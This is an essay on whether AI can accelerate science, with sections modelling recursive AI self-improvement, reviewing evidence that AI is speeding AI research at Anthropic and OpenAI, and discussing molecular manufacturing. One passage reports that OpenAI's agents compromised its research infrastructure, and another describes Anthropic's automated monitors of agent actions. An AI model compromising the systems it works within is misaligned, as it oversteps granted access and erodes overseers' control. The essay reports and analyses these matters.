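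How much human understanding matters also depends on the goal. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it may matter less in weather forecasting or making new materials, where people mainly want something that works. They call pure mathematics an extreme case of the opposite, because understanding is the goal itself.

In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman compares the present to the productivity paradox, the long period when companies bought computers without any clear gain in national productivity. American productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s, so the comparison is better evidence that AI's benefits to science will be delayed than that they will never come.

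Both sides can cite the mathematics of 2026. OpenAI's model appears to have settled a question that people had failed to answer for about 90 years, a far bigger advance than just another paper. But over two dozen Fields medallists signed an open letter warning that the race to solve problems threatens the purpose of mathematics, and in early November mathematicians were still trying to understand the Navier–Stokes proof. Once Lean has checked a theorem, researchers can build on it before anyone understands why it is true, but they can't learn new methods from the proof until someone understands it.

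## Could automated AI research speed itself up?

AI research avoids many of these delays because its experiments run on computers. Unlike advances in most other fields, better AI software can also give a laboratory more machine researchers, or more capable ones, without new chips.

That creates a loop:

1. Machine researchers find a better way to train or run AI models.
2. The laboratory uses it to build a better model, or to run the existing one more cheaply.
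3. The same chips now support more machine researchers, or better ones.
4. The improved workforce finds the next advance sooner than the old one would have.

An advance in AI can speed up research but also make the next advance harder to find, so an intelligence explosion might not follow, although Good wrote that it "unquestionably" would. If the difficulty grows faster than the workforce, AI research will keep improving AI, but each improvement will take longer.

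In a 2025 study for the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked whether better software alone could sustain an acceleration in this loop if hardware stayed constant. They counted everything except the chips as software, including training methods, data, and the tools and prompts that people add to a finished model. They concluded that better software plausibly could, because AI software seems to have improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. Their best guess is that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months.

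### When does the loop accelerate?

In the research equation, d*A*/d*t* = *A*<sup>1−β</sup> × *E*<sup>λ</sup>, more effort (*E*) improves the technology (*A*), but better technology doesn't add any effort. Full automation supplies the missing link. Chan and colleagues consider two ways it could work:

- *A* measures how cheaply a laboratory can run a model. Doubling *A* then lets it run twice as many machine researchers.
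- *A* measures how cheaply a laboratory can train a model to a given level. Doubling *A* then gives it better researchers instead of more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that this is worth as much as doubling their number, and admit that the assumption is questionable.

Either way, effort grows in proportion to the quality of the software, so *E* = *kA* for some constant *k*. Putting that into the research equation gives

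d*A*/d*t* = *k*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

Dividing by *A* gives a percentage rate of progress proportional to *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>. As the software improves, this rate rises if λ is larger than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. Researchers usually write the condition for a rising rate as *r* > 1, where *r* = λ/β is called the returns to research effort.

The figures in Bloom and colleagues imply an *r* of about 0.3 for the American economy and about 5 for the density of computer chips. Chips didn't cause an explosion despite their high *r* because companies still had to hire people to design them. An *r* above 1 produces acceleration only when better technology enlarges the research effort. Automation could still speed up a field with an *r* below 1 by giving the laboratory a large workforce, but the speedup would fade.

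### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

To estimate how quickly the loop might accelerate, Chan and colleagues use numbers from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Averaged over three subfields of AI research, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. The difference between λ and β is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality makes progress 2<sup>0.39</sup>, or about 1.31, times as fast.
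2. Each doubling therefore takes about 76 percent as long as the one before.
3. For progress to become ten times as fast, software quality has to double about 8.5 times, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine.
4. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software now takes to double training efficiency.

| Doubling | Time it takes | Total time so far | Software quality compared with the start |
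|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 2 times |
| 3rd | 2.6 months | 10.5 months | 8 times |
| 5th | 1.5 months | 14 months | 32 times |
| 7th | 0.9 months | 16 months | 128 times |
| 9th | 0.5 months | 17 months | 512 times |

After 17 months, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks. If doubling times kept shrinking in the same way, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months. Chan and colleagues don't expect that. They write that physical and computational limits must eventually push *r* below 1, though nobody knows how much progress would come first.

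The time needed to reach the tenfold pace depends on the starting pace. With Forethought's doubling time of six months, it would take 23 months instead of 17. But the calculation starts from the pace that today's researchers have achieved, so it leaves out any immediate jump when a laboratory replaces thousands of people with millions of machines. Such a jump would shorten the wait.

Speeding up software progress would speed up AI progress by a smaller factor. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent AI progress came from more computing and half from better software. On that assumption, software progress ten times as fast on a fixed set of chips would make AI improve about five times as fast as it does now.

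The weakest number in the calculation may be the λ of 1.40, because economists usually expect a λ of 1 or less. The agents that rebuilt pandoc had a λ of about 0.4. Even if *r* stays at 1.39, the value in Chan and colleagues' calculation, a lower λ makes the acceleration much more gradual:

| λ | β | Improvement in software before progress is ten times as fast | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 370-fold | 17 months |
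| 1 | 0.72 | 3,900-fold | 23 months |
| 0.4 | 0.29 | Almost a billionfold | 4.5 years |

Software might well become 370 times more efficient, since matching GPT-2 already takes 700 times less training time than it did in 2019. A billionfold improvement is much less plausible. An *r* above 1 isn't enough to predict a large acceleration, because software might reach its limits first.

### How well does anyone know *r*?

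Ho and Whitfill found central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. Their 90 percent intervals for the three subfields were 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the third excludes values below 1, at which the loop would fade. If *r* were 0.73 and λ were 1, each doubling would take 30 percent longer than the last.

Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. They measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield. Defining a subfield too narrowly would leave out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped, while defining it too broadly would include people who contributed nothing. Either mistake could push their estimate of *r* up or down.

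Chan and colleagues give several reasons why the true value might be higher:

- Most estimates cover only the main training run. They leave out later training and better tools, which can also make a model much more useful.
- Better models could add more effort than the calculation assumes, if numbers can't make up for talent.
- Machine researchers may find kinds of progress that need few experiments.

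It might also be lower. The estimates measure the efficiency of training, while the number of machine researchers depends on the efficiency of running them, and nobody knows whether the two have similar returns. More seriously, the data come from years when laboratories were rapidly buying more chips, and some new methods help only on large computers. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains only when there is plenty of computing for training. Some of the progress that researchers credit to better software may therefore also have needed the extra chips, which a software-only explosion would not have.

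### Experiments need chips too

Machine researchers have to test their ideas, which takes experimental compute, the computing used to run experiments rather than the researchers themselves. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its products, and the rest for experiments and other training runs that didn't directly produce a released model.

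A software-only loop would add researchers without adding chips for their experiments. If OpenAI had the 20 million machine researchers in Chan and colleagues' middle estimate and another 480,000 H100 chips for experiments, each researcher could use one chip for about 35 minutes a day. That is enough for seven of the five-minute training runs in *AutoScientists*, but far too little to test an idea at the scale of a commercial model.

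How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure that from how AI companies' use of researchers and chips changed with the relative prices of the two. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software-only intelligence explosion is impossible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

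Better software may not solve the problem, even though it reduces the computation each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments of the same quality on the same chips, but its largest training run also becomes twice as powerful. If an experiment has to be, say, a hundredth of the size of that run to be informative, the experiments must grow too, and the laboratory can't run any more of them than before.

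Some evidence suggests that the gains from better methods depend on model size. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that his University of Chicago team found, roughly, that the new methods that help large models most also take the most computing to discover and confirm. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate that better methods have made training 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models but only 1.5 times as efficient for small ones.

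Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show what this could mean. Suppose a model's capability equals its training compute multiplied by the smaller of its algorithms' quality and its training compute. With 100 units of compute, raising algorithm quality from 10 to 100 makes the model ten times as capable. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 has no effect until the laboratory gets more chips.

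But the bias towards large models may come from how companies have worked. Researchers who expected bigger computers every year had little reason to look for methods that suit small models. Cunningham and colleagues point out that machine researchers with a fixed set of chips would have a strong reason to look, as university laboratories already do. Chan and colleagues add that researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and might learn to do it better.

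Even a serious shortage of experimental compute could leave room for a big acceleration. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a formula like Benjamin Jones's, in which the scarcer input limits how much the other can contribute. With a bottleneck strength of −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. With Jones's typical value of −1, and equal weight on thinking and experiments, they would only double it. Davidson quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate of the bottleneck's strength.

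### How long does one turn of the loop take?

The research equation assumes that progress is continuous and that every small discovery immediately improves the researchers who made it. But a better training method helps only after the laboratory has trained a model with it, which can take three months or more. By the ninth doubling in Chan and colleagues' calculation, software quality has to double in about two weeks, which is too short for a training run of that length.

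A laboratory might avoid part of the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training. Forethought cites an analysis in which a single improvement of this kind often raised performance in a particular area as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold one. More efficient training also shortens the run needed to reach a given level of performance. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

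The philosopher Toby Ord worked out what the delay does to the mathematics. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one trip around the loop the "generation time". He shows that for progress to become infinite by a particular date, as the research equation implies when *r* is above 1, two things must both be true:

- The generation times have to shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total.
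- The improvements must add up to more than any fixed amount.

Ord gives an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined machine researchers doubling the speed of computers. If the first doubling takes two years, the researchers then think twice as fast and need only one year for the second, half a year for the third, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then take four years in total. If the doublings instead took one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, their total time would grow without limit, and computer speed would never become infinite.

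Ord thinks generation times almost certainly can't shrink to zero. An agent can rewrite its own instructions in seconds, but such fast loops change only a small part of the system and would probably soon run out of improvements. Improving the main training process takes months, and designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades.

With a minimum generation time, progress can't become infinite in a finite time, but it can still be extremely fast. Suppose each generation takes three months and raises the level of software by the square of its current value. A level of 2 then becomes 6, then 42, then 1,806 after nine months.

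Ord considers a less dramatic sequence quite plausible. Progress would first accelerate as machines shorten each cycle of improvement, then settle at a faster percentage rate once the cycles can't get any shorter, and finally level off as the software approaches its limits. He also warns that even a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would deliver a decade of progress every year and could be dangerous.

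His analysis suggests that an explosion would be hard to recognise from its early stages. Monthly growth of 10 percent, then 20, then 30 looks like the start of one, but if the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, progress would never become infinite. Whether it does depends on what happens much later, which early measurements can't show. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), based on an interview recorded in July, Ord says the loop probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he still finds one credible.

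### Data and the tasks left to people

AI models also need training data. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even today's rate of progress after 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for models that surpass them. Developers have partly overcome this limit in mathematics and coding, where models can learn from attempts that a computer checks. This approach also suits AI research but is much less suited to biology.

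A loop that depends on easily checked results might therefore improve AI unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help make algorithms more efficient, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. The narrow ones could accelerate without the broad ones. Machine researchers might then transform mathematics while making slow progress in messier fields, and an intelligence explosion inside AI laboratories would do less for medicine than the popular argument assumes. But Cunningham and colleagues also think a narrow system could discover something broadly useful, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

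Some parts of AI research may stay difficult to automate, which would limit the overall speedup, as Amdahl's law describes. If training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and machines can improve only one of them, training can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the part that machines can't improve uses most of the computing.

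Machines that also improve hardware could strengthen the loop. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) model several kinds of research that help each other. Suppose that making software 1 percent better speeds up software progress by 0.7 percent and hardware progress by 0.4 percent, and that making hardware 1 percent better speeds up hardware progress by 0.7 percent and software progress by 0.4 percent. Neither field could sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.7 is less than 1. But when both get 1 percent better, each speeds up by 1.1 percent, which is more than 1 percent, so the two accelerate together.

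In Chan and colleagues' model, fast enough automation of software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate. Nobody has good data yet on which tasks those are or how much they would slow research down.

In another loop, better AI can bring in revenue that pays for more chips and data, which produce better AI. Both of these larger loops could relieve the shortage of chips that limits a software-only explosion, but they are slower because hardware improvements usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

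### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Chan and colleagues' calculation begins once machines do all AI research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop can already sustain an acceleration while people still do much of the work. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

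Their test works like this:

1. Suppose better algorithms triple the efficiency of training. In Epoch AI's data, that is worth about seven points on the index.
2. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. That suggests an *r* of about 1, counting chips as well as researchers in the effort.
3. With an *r* of 1, the next tripling comes as quickly as the last only if research effort has also tripled.
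4. The seven extra points must therefore make AI research about three times as productive, which takes a gain of roughly 15 percent per point.

They then roughly estimate the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. At the time, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made programmers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is a gain of 9 percent per point, so by this estimate the loop can't yet sustain an acceleration.

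Cunningham and colleagues emphasise that they are very uncertain about both numbers. The threshold changes a great deal with the two growth rates behind it:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
| 3-fold | 10-fold | 32% |

One estimate they cite puts the growth of algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort has only tripled, the threshold is below 9 percent and the loop may already be strong enough. But effort may also have more than tripled. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

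The 9 percent figure relies on what employees believe about their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If AI had only doubled productivity, the gain would be 4 percent per point. The survey was also about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and it covered only people's work, which is just one input to AI research.

Other evidence suggests that adding machine effort currently helps less than adding people. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had AI agents look for ways to train the small language model NanoGPT faster. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Spending on human researchers kept producing improvements for longer.

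But the gain per point has probably been rising, which an average over 16 points doesn't show. If the entire fourfold increase had come with the latest eight points, each point would have made researchers about 19 percent more productive, above the 15 percent threshold.

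## How much has AI sped up AI research so far?

Estimates of the loop's strength depend on how much more productive AI has already made researchers, and for a long time most of the evidence came from asking researchers themselves. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published counts of the work their agents do, and outside evaluators examined Anthropic's internal data. Both companies run large numbers of agents on AI research, which is the closest anyone has come to testing whether thousands of machines could accelerate it.

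### Thirty thousand agents at work

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic also said that Claude, its AI model, "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February.

The 26 percent comes from a prototype index that rates work on a scale designed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 to AL5, and these levels matter most here:

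- **AL0:** People do the work without AI.
- **AL3:** AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- **AL4, or "leads":** AI does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises.
- **AL5:** AI finds a problem, decides what to do about it, tests a solution and puts it into use without any human involvement.

Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from internal records such as Slack messages. More than 90 percent of the work was rated AL3 or AL4, and none was rated AL5. If the models tend to overrate AI's contribution, the index is too high, and readers can't check because the records are private.

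The index measures how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the work goes. By Amdahl's law, if AI did its 26 percent instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. A larger speedup would have to come mostly from AI helping people with the other tasks.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked fewer total hours than the people. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, was running more than $600 worth of agents a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, which would come to more than $150,000 over 250 working days. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they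 could replace.

Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an October study by Anthropic, which found that employees' agents worked six times as many hours as the employees did but spent about 80 percent of each session waiting for human input. The share of sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 percent in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) reports from the same study that reading everything Claude produced could take more than half the working week on some teams.

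Anthropic also uses AI for some of the supervision. An automated monitor screens every action before an agent takes it, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Each week, a second system flags roughly 100,000 records of agent activity for further automated review and passes about 50 of them to people. This saves a great deal of human time, but it relies on the monitors detecting the problems that matter.

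### What can an automated research intern do?

In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

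The intern needs a lot of help. Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI program to judge whether agents had succeeded and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. If most of those were failures, the true success rates would be lower than the published ones.

OpenAI says that agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, across several levels of difficulty. The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. They disagree partly about how large a change counts as acceleration. Even if success rates were flat, agents could contribute more each month because researchers are giving them more tasks.

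Agents have taken over some routine work. OpenAI's researchers used to ask other teams for help when an experiment broke, but posts in one of the main internal channels for such requests have declined, and one team has stopped holding help sessions. However, high-level planning still makes up a minimal share of what agents write.

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on the whole research process in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), giving them questions from two unpublished projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one project with another company's model gave a similar outcome. Two projects are too few to estimate a failure rate.

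### Why a 52-fold gain can nearly disappear

In one of Anthropic's tests, a model tries to make AI training code run faster. An earlier version of Claude made the code about 3 times as fast, and a later one about 52 times as fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025.

Neither figure means that Anthropic's research is going 52 times, or even eight times, as fast. The test measures how fast the finished code runs, which is different from how quickly researchers make discoveries. Even if AI did make some research tasks 52 times faster, Amdahl's law would limit the effect on a whole project:

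| Share of the work that goes 52 times faster | Speed of the whole project |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.1 times |
| 50 percent | 2 times |
| 90 percent | 8.5 times |

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. Its active experimenters were each running more experiments in August than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but the company had also acquired much more computing power, so agents don't account for all of the increase.

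### Is AI itself improving faster?

We can avoid guessing how much each task matters by checking whether new models are improving faster than earlier ones did. In May 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell. Claude Mythos, a model with dramatic hacking abilities, looked like a jump, but it was only one model, and the jump might have come from Anthropic using an unusually large amount of computing power to train it.

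In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version was less definite and gave a central estimate of just under two times the pace without AI, though Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. In September, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report published with the model, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI.

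The most detailed evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had access to scores for unreleased models and data on computing and staffing, and it interviewed about 15 employees. The work took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for more than eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free tokens from the company.

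METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

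*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests the estimate may fall because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

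Public models alone show little acceleration. On Epoch AI's index, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to Epoch AI's trend of 14 or 15 since 2024. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated a higher acceleration at Anthropic than the 1.7 times the Claude Haiku 5.5 system card had given, because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

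### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

AI progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing the research. *METR Time Horizons* points out that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising roughly twice as fast in early 2024, when AI agents could not yet do much research. Another doubling of the rate would therefore not be enough to show that AI caused it.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the recent acceleration, which answers Todd's main doubt about Mythos. It thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025, and guesses that AI now accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. That also fits the Opus 5.5 system card, since the overall pace could nearly double without AI alone having doubled it.

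The 80 percent figure is hard to check. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that explaining exactly what drives the speedup could help competitors go faster too, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that withholding these details makes METR's work harder to verify, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

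The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, so the models may be improving more slowly at messier work. METR thinks the old rate may have been unusually low, which would make the new one look more impressive. It saw no sign that a shortage of computing, data or new methods would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and has little confidence in this conclusion.

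In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, where AI develops its own successors without people, less than a year away. The evidence doesn't support much confidence in that extrapolation. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI still helps mainly as an assistant, and a doubling doesn't show that the gain from each new model is large enough to keep the acceleration going. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the gain needed is 15 percent per index point, and Chan and colleagues judge that newer systems are probably approaching that threshold.

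### What people believe and what experiments find

Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them are much higher than METR's estimate of the overall pace, and they have risen quickly:

| Who gave the estimate | Model or date | How much AI helped, by their own account |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff | 2025 | 1.5 times as productive |
| People in a METR survey | March 2026 | 2 times as much value, 3 times the speed |
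| Anthropic staff | Claude Mythos Preview | about 4 times as productive |
| Anthropic staff | Claude Mythos 5 | about 6 times as productive |
| Anthropic staff | Best internal model, October 2026 | about 12 times as productive |

The 2025 figure comes from a survey by Anthropic, whose staff said they used Claude in 60 percent of their work. The last two rows come from informal Slack polls described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treats the twelvefold estimate as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up each employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

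The survey questions also measure different things. In May 2026, METR said it expects gains in speed to be larger than gains in value. A researcher might use AI to make ten charts in the time it used to take to make one, but if only two are useful, the researcher is working ten times as fast and producing at most twice as much value. The same respondents recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, and expected it to make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027.

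In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source programmers to complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

That result is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, which are far more capable, but it is a good reason to distrust self-reports. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR criticised the company for relying on a staff survey, partly because earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. METR also objected to the survey's size and wording.

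METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, but reported in February 2026 that many programmers had refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. If those are the programmers AI helps most, testing only the rest will make AI look less useful than it is. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time programmers who ran several agents at once. It judged the data unreliable, but thought AI was probably helping programmers more than it had in early 2025.

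We therefore lack good controlled evidence on the newest agents, just when the self-reports have become most dramatic. A company could get around people's refusal to work without AI by randomly giving some teams a new model a few weeks before others. It would have to compare the teams' research results instead of how much code they wrote.

### What the agents add

The agents fall short of what a simple headcount would suggest. Very roughly, 30,000 agents working around the clock would do the work of about 131,000 full-time researchers if each hour of their work were worth an hour of a researcher's time.

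To compare that with the estimated speedup, suppose that half of AI progress normally comes from more computing, which didn't grow any faster. For AI to raise the overall pace to 1.7 times the old rate, software progress must then have become about 2.4 times as fast. If Anthropic has 2,000 human researchers, the number of extra researchers that would produce this gain depends on λ, the elasticity in the research equation:

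| λ | Extra researchers needed for the same gain | Value of an agent's hour compared with a researcher's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,800 | 2 percent |
| 0.4 | 16,000 | 12 percent |

The true value of the agents' work may be higher, because Anthropic probably had fewer of them for most of the year and the models they helped to build take months to train. The number of researchers is also an assumption. Still, the first large trial of machine researchers has produced a much smaller speedup than you would expect from the number of agents, though doubling the pace of research would be remarkable in almost any field.

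AI companies can also choose to go more slowly. In July 2026, after OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service it used to run training and brought it back with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. When it tightened security around its new model Astra in August, Astra-class models' use of computing in the affected work fell by 59 percent in a week, but researchers made up about 85 percent of the drop by switching to other models. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies in September to slow down voluntarily. Amodei also asked the industry to slow down that month. If companies do so, the pace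 of AI research will depend partly on how much risk people will accept, although restricting one model may do little if researchers can move their work to another.

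## Could machine researchers bring molecular manufacturing sooner?

Molecular manufacturing is a harder test for machine researchers than AI research, because it needs physical tools that nobody has built and scientists disagree about whether the full version is possible. If it is impossible, machine researchers can't bring it sooner, though they might help settle the disagreement.

### From assemblers to factories

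In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined "assemblers", machines far too small to see. In his description, quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a device reads instructions from a tape and moves an arm that adds groups of atoms to an unfinished structure, where they bond on contact. He expected the arm to be very fast because it would be about fifty million times shorter than a human arm. He pointed out that some enzymes, which speed up reactions in living cells, already process almost a million molecules per second.

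Some assemblers would also copy themselves, so people pictured swarms of them building things the way microbes do. According to Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, Drexler and others later found this approach was far from the most efficient. In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler analysed factories instead. Conveyors would carry reactive molecules to tiny devices that hold them in exact positions, and larger devices would join the resulting parts into bigger ones.

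Drexler calls the central step "mechanosynthesis", which means using mechanical motion to form a chemical bond at a chosen place. In a flask, molecules collide at random, and chemists control the result by choosing molecules that react only at certain points. In Drexler's factory, a machine would make two molecules react by bringing them together.

Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) lists the main figures from *Nanosystems*. The table compares some of them with things that exist.

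| Capability | Drexler's calculation | Nearest existing comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of one device | More than a million operations per second | Almost a million molecules per second for a fast enzyme |
| Time to make a one-kilogram object | Under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours | None with atomic precision |
| Time for factories to double their own number | Under 10,000 seconds | About 1,200 seconds for fast-growing bacteria |
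| Computing per watt | 10<sup>16</sup> instructions per second | About 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second for an H100 chip |

Life therefore already matches two of these speeds, but with soft, wet machinery that makes a narrow range of materials.

The one-kilogram figure depends on an enormous number of devices working at once. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> atoms. If one device placed a million atoms per second, it would take more than a trillion years to finish. To finish in 10,000 seconds, the factory would need about five million billion of these devices, and nobody has built one yet.

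### Fat fingers, sticky fingers and water

The best-known critic of these ideas was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow molecules made of carbon. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, he argued that an assembler would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms involved in a reaction, and that the fingers would be too fat to fit because they would be made of atoms too. He also argued that they would be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off.

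Smalley concluded that self-replicating mechanical nanobots were impossible. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that his objections are to mechanosynthesis, not to self-replication, so they would apply equally to a factory that never copied itself.

Two years later the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* published four letters in which the two men argued, with an introduction by Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers that hold individual atoms. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose bonds alone hold their atoms in place.

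Smalley then asked what would position the molecules. He argued that something like an enzyme would need water, and that water-based chemistry can't make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without them, he said, and positioning the molecules would add control over where each reaction happens. Keeping molecules apart until they were needed would also prevent most unwanted reactions. He expected the steps to be as reliable as switching operations in a computer.

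Smalley wasn't persuaded. He agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one. He suspected that only "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

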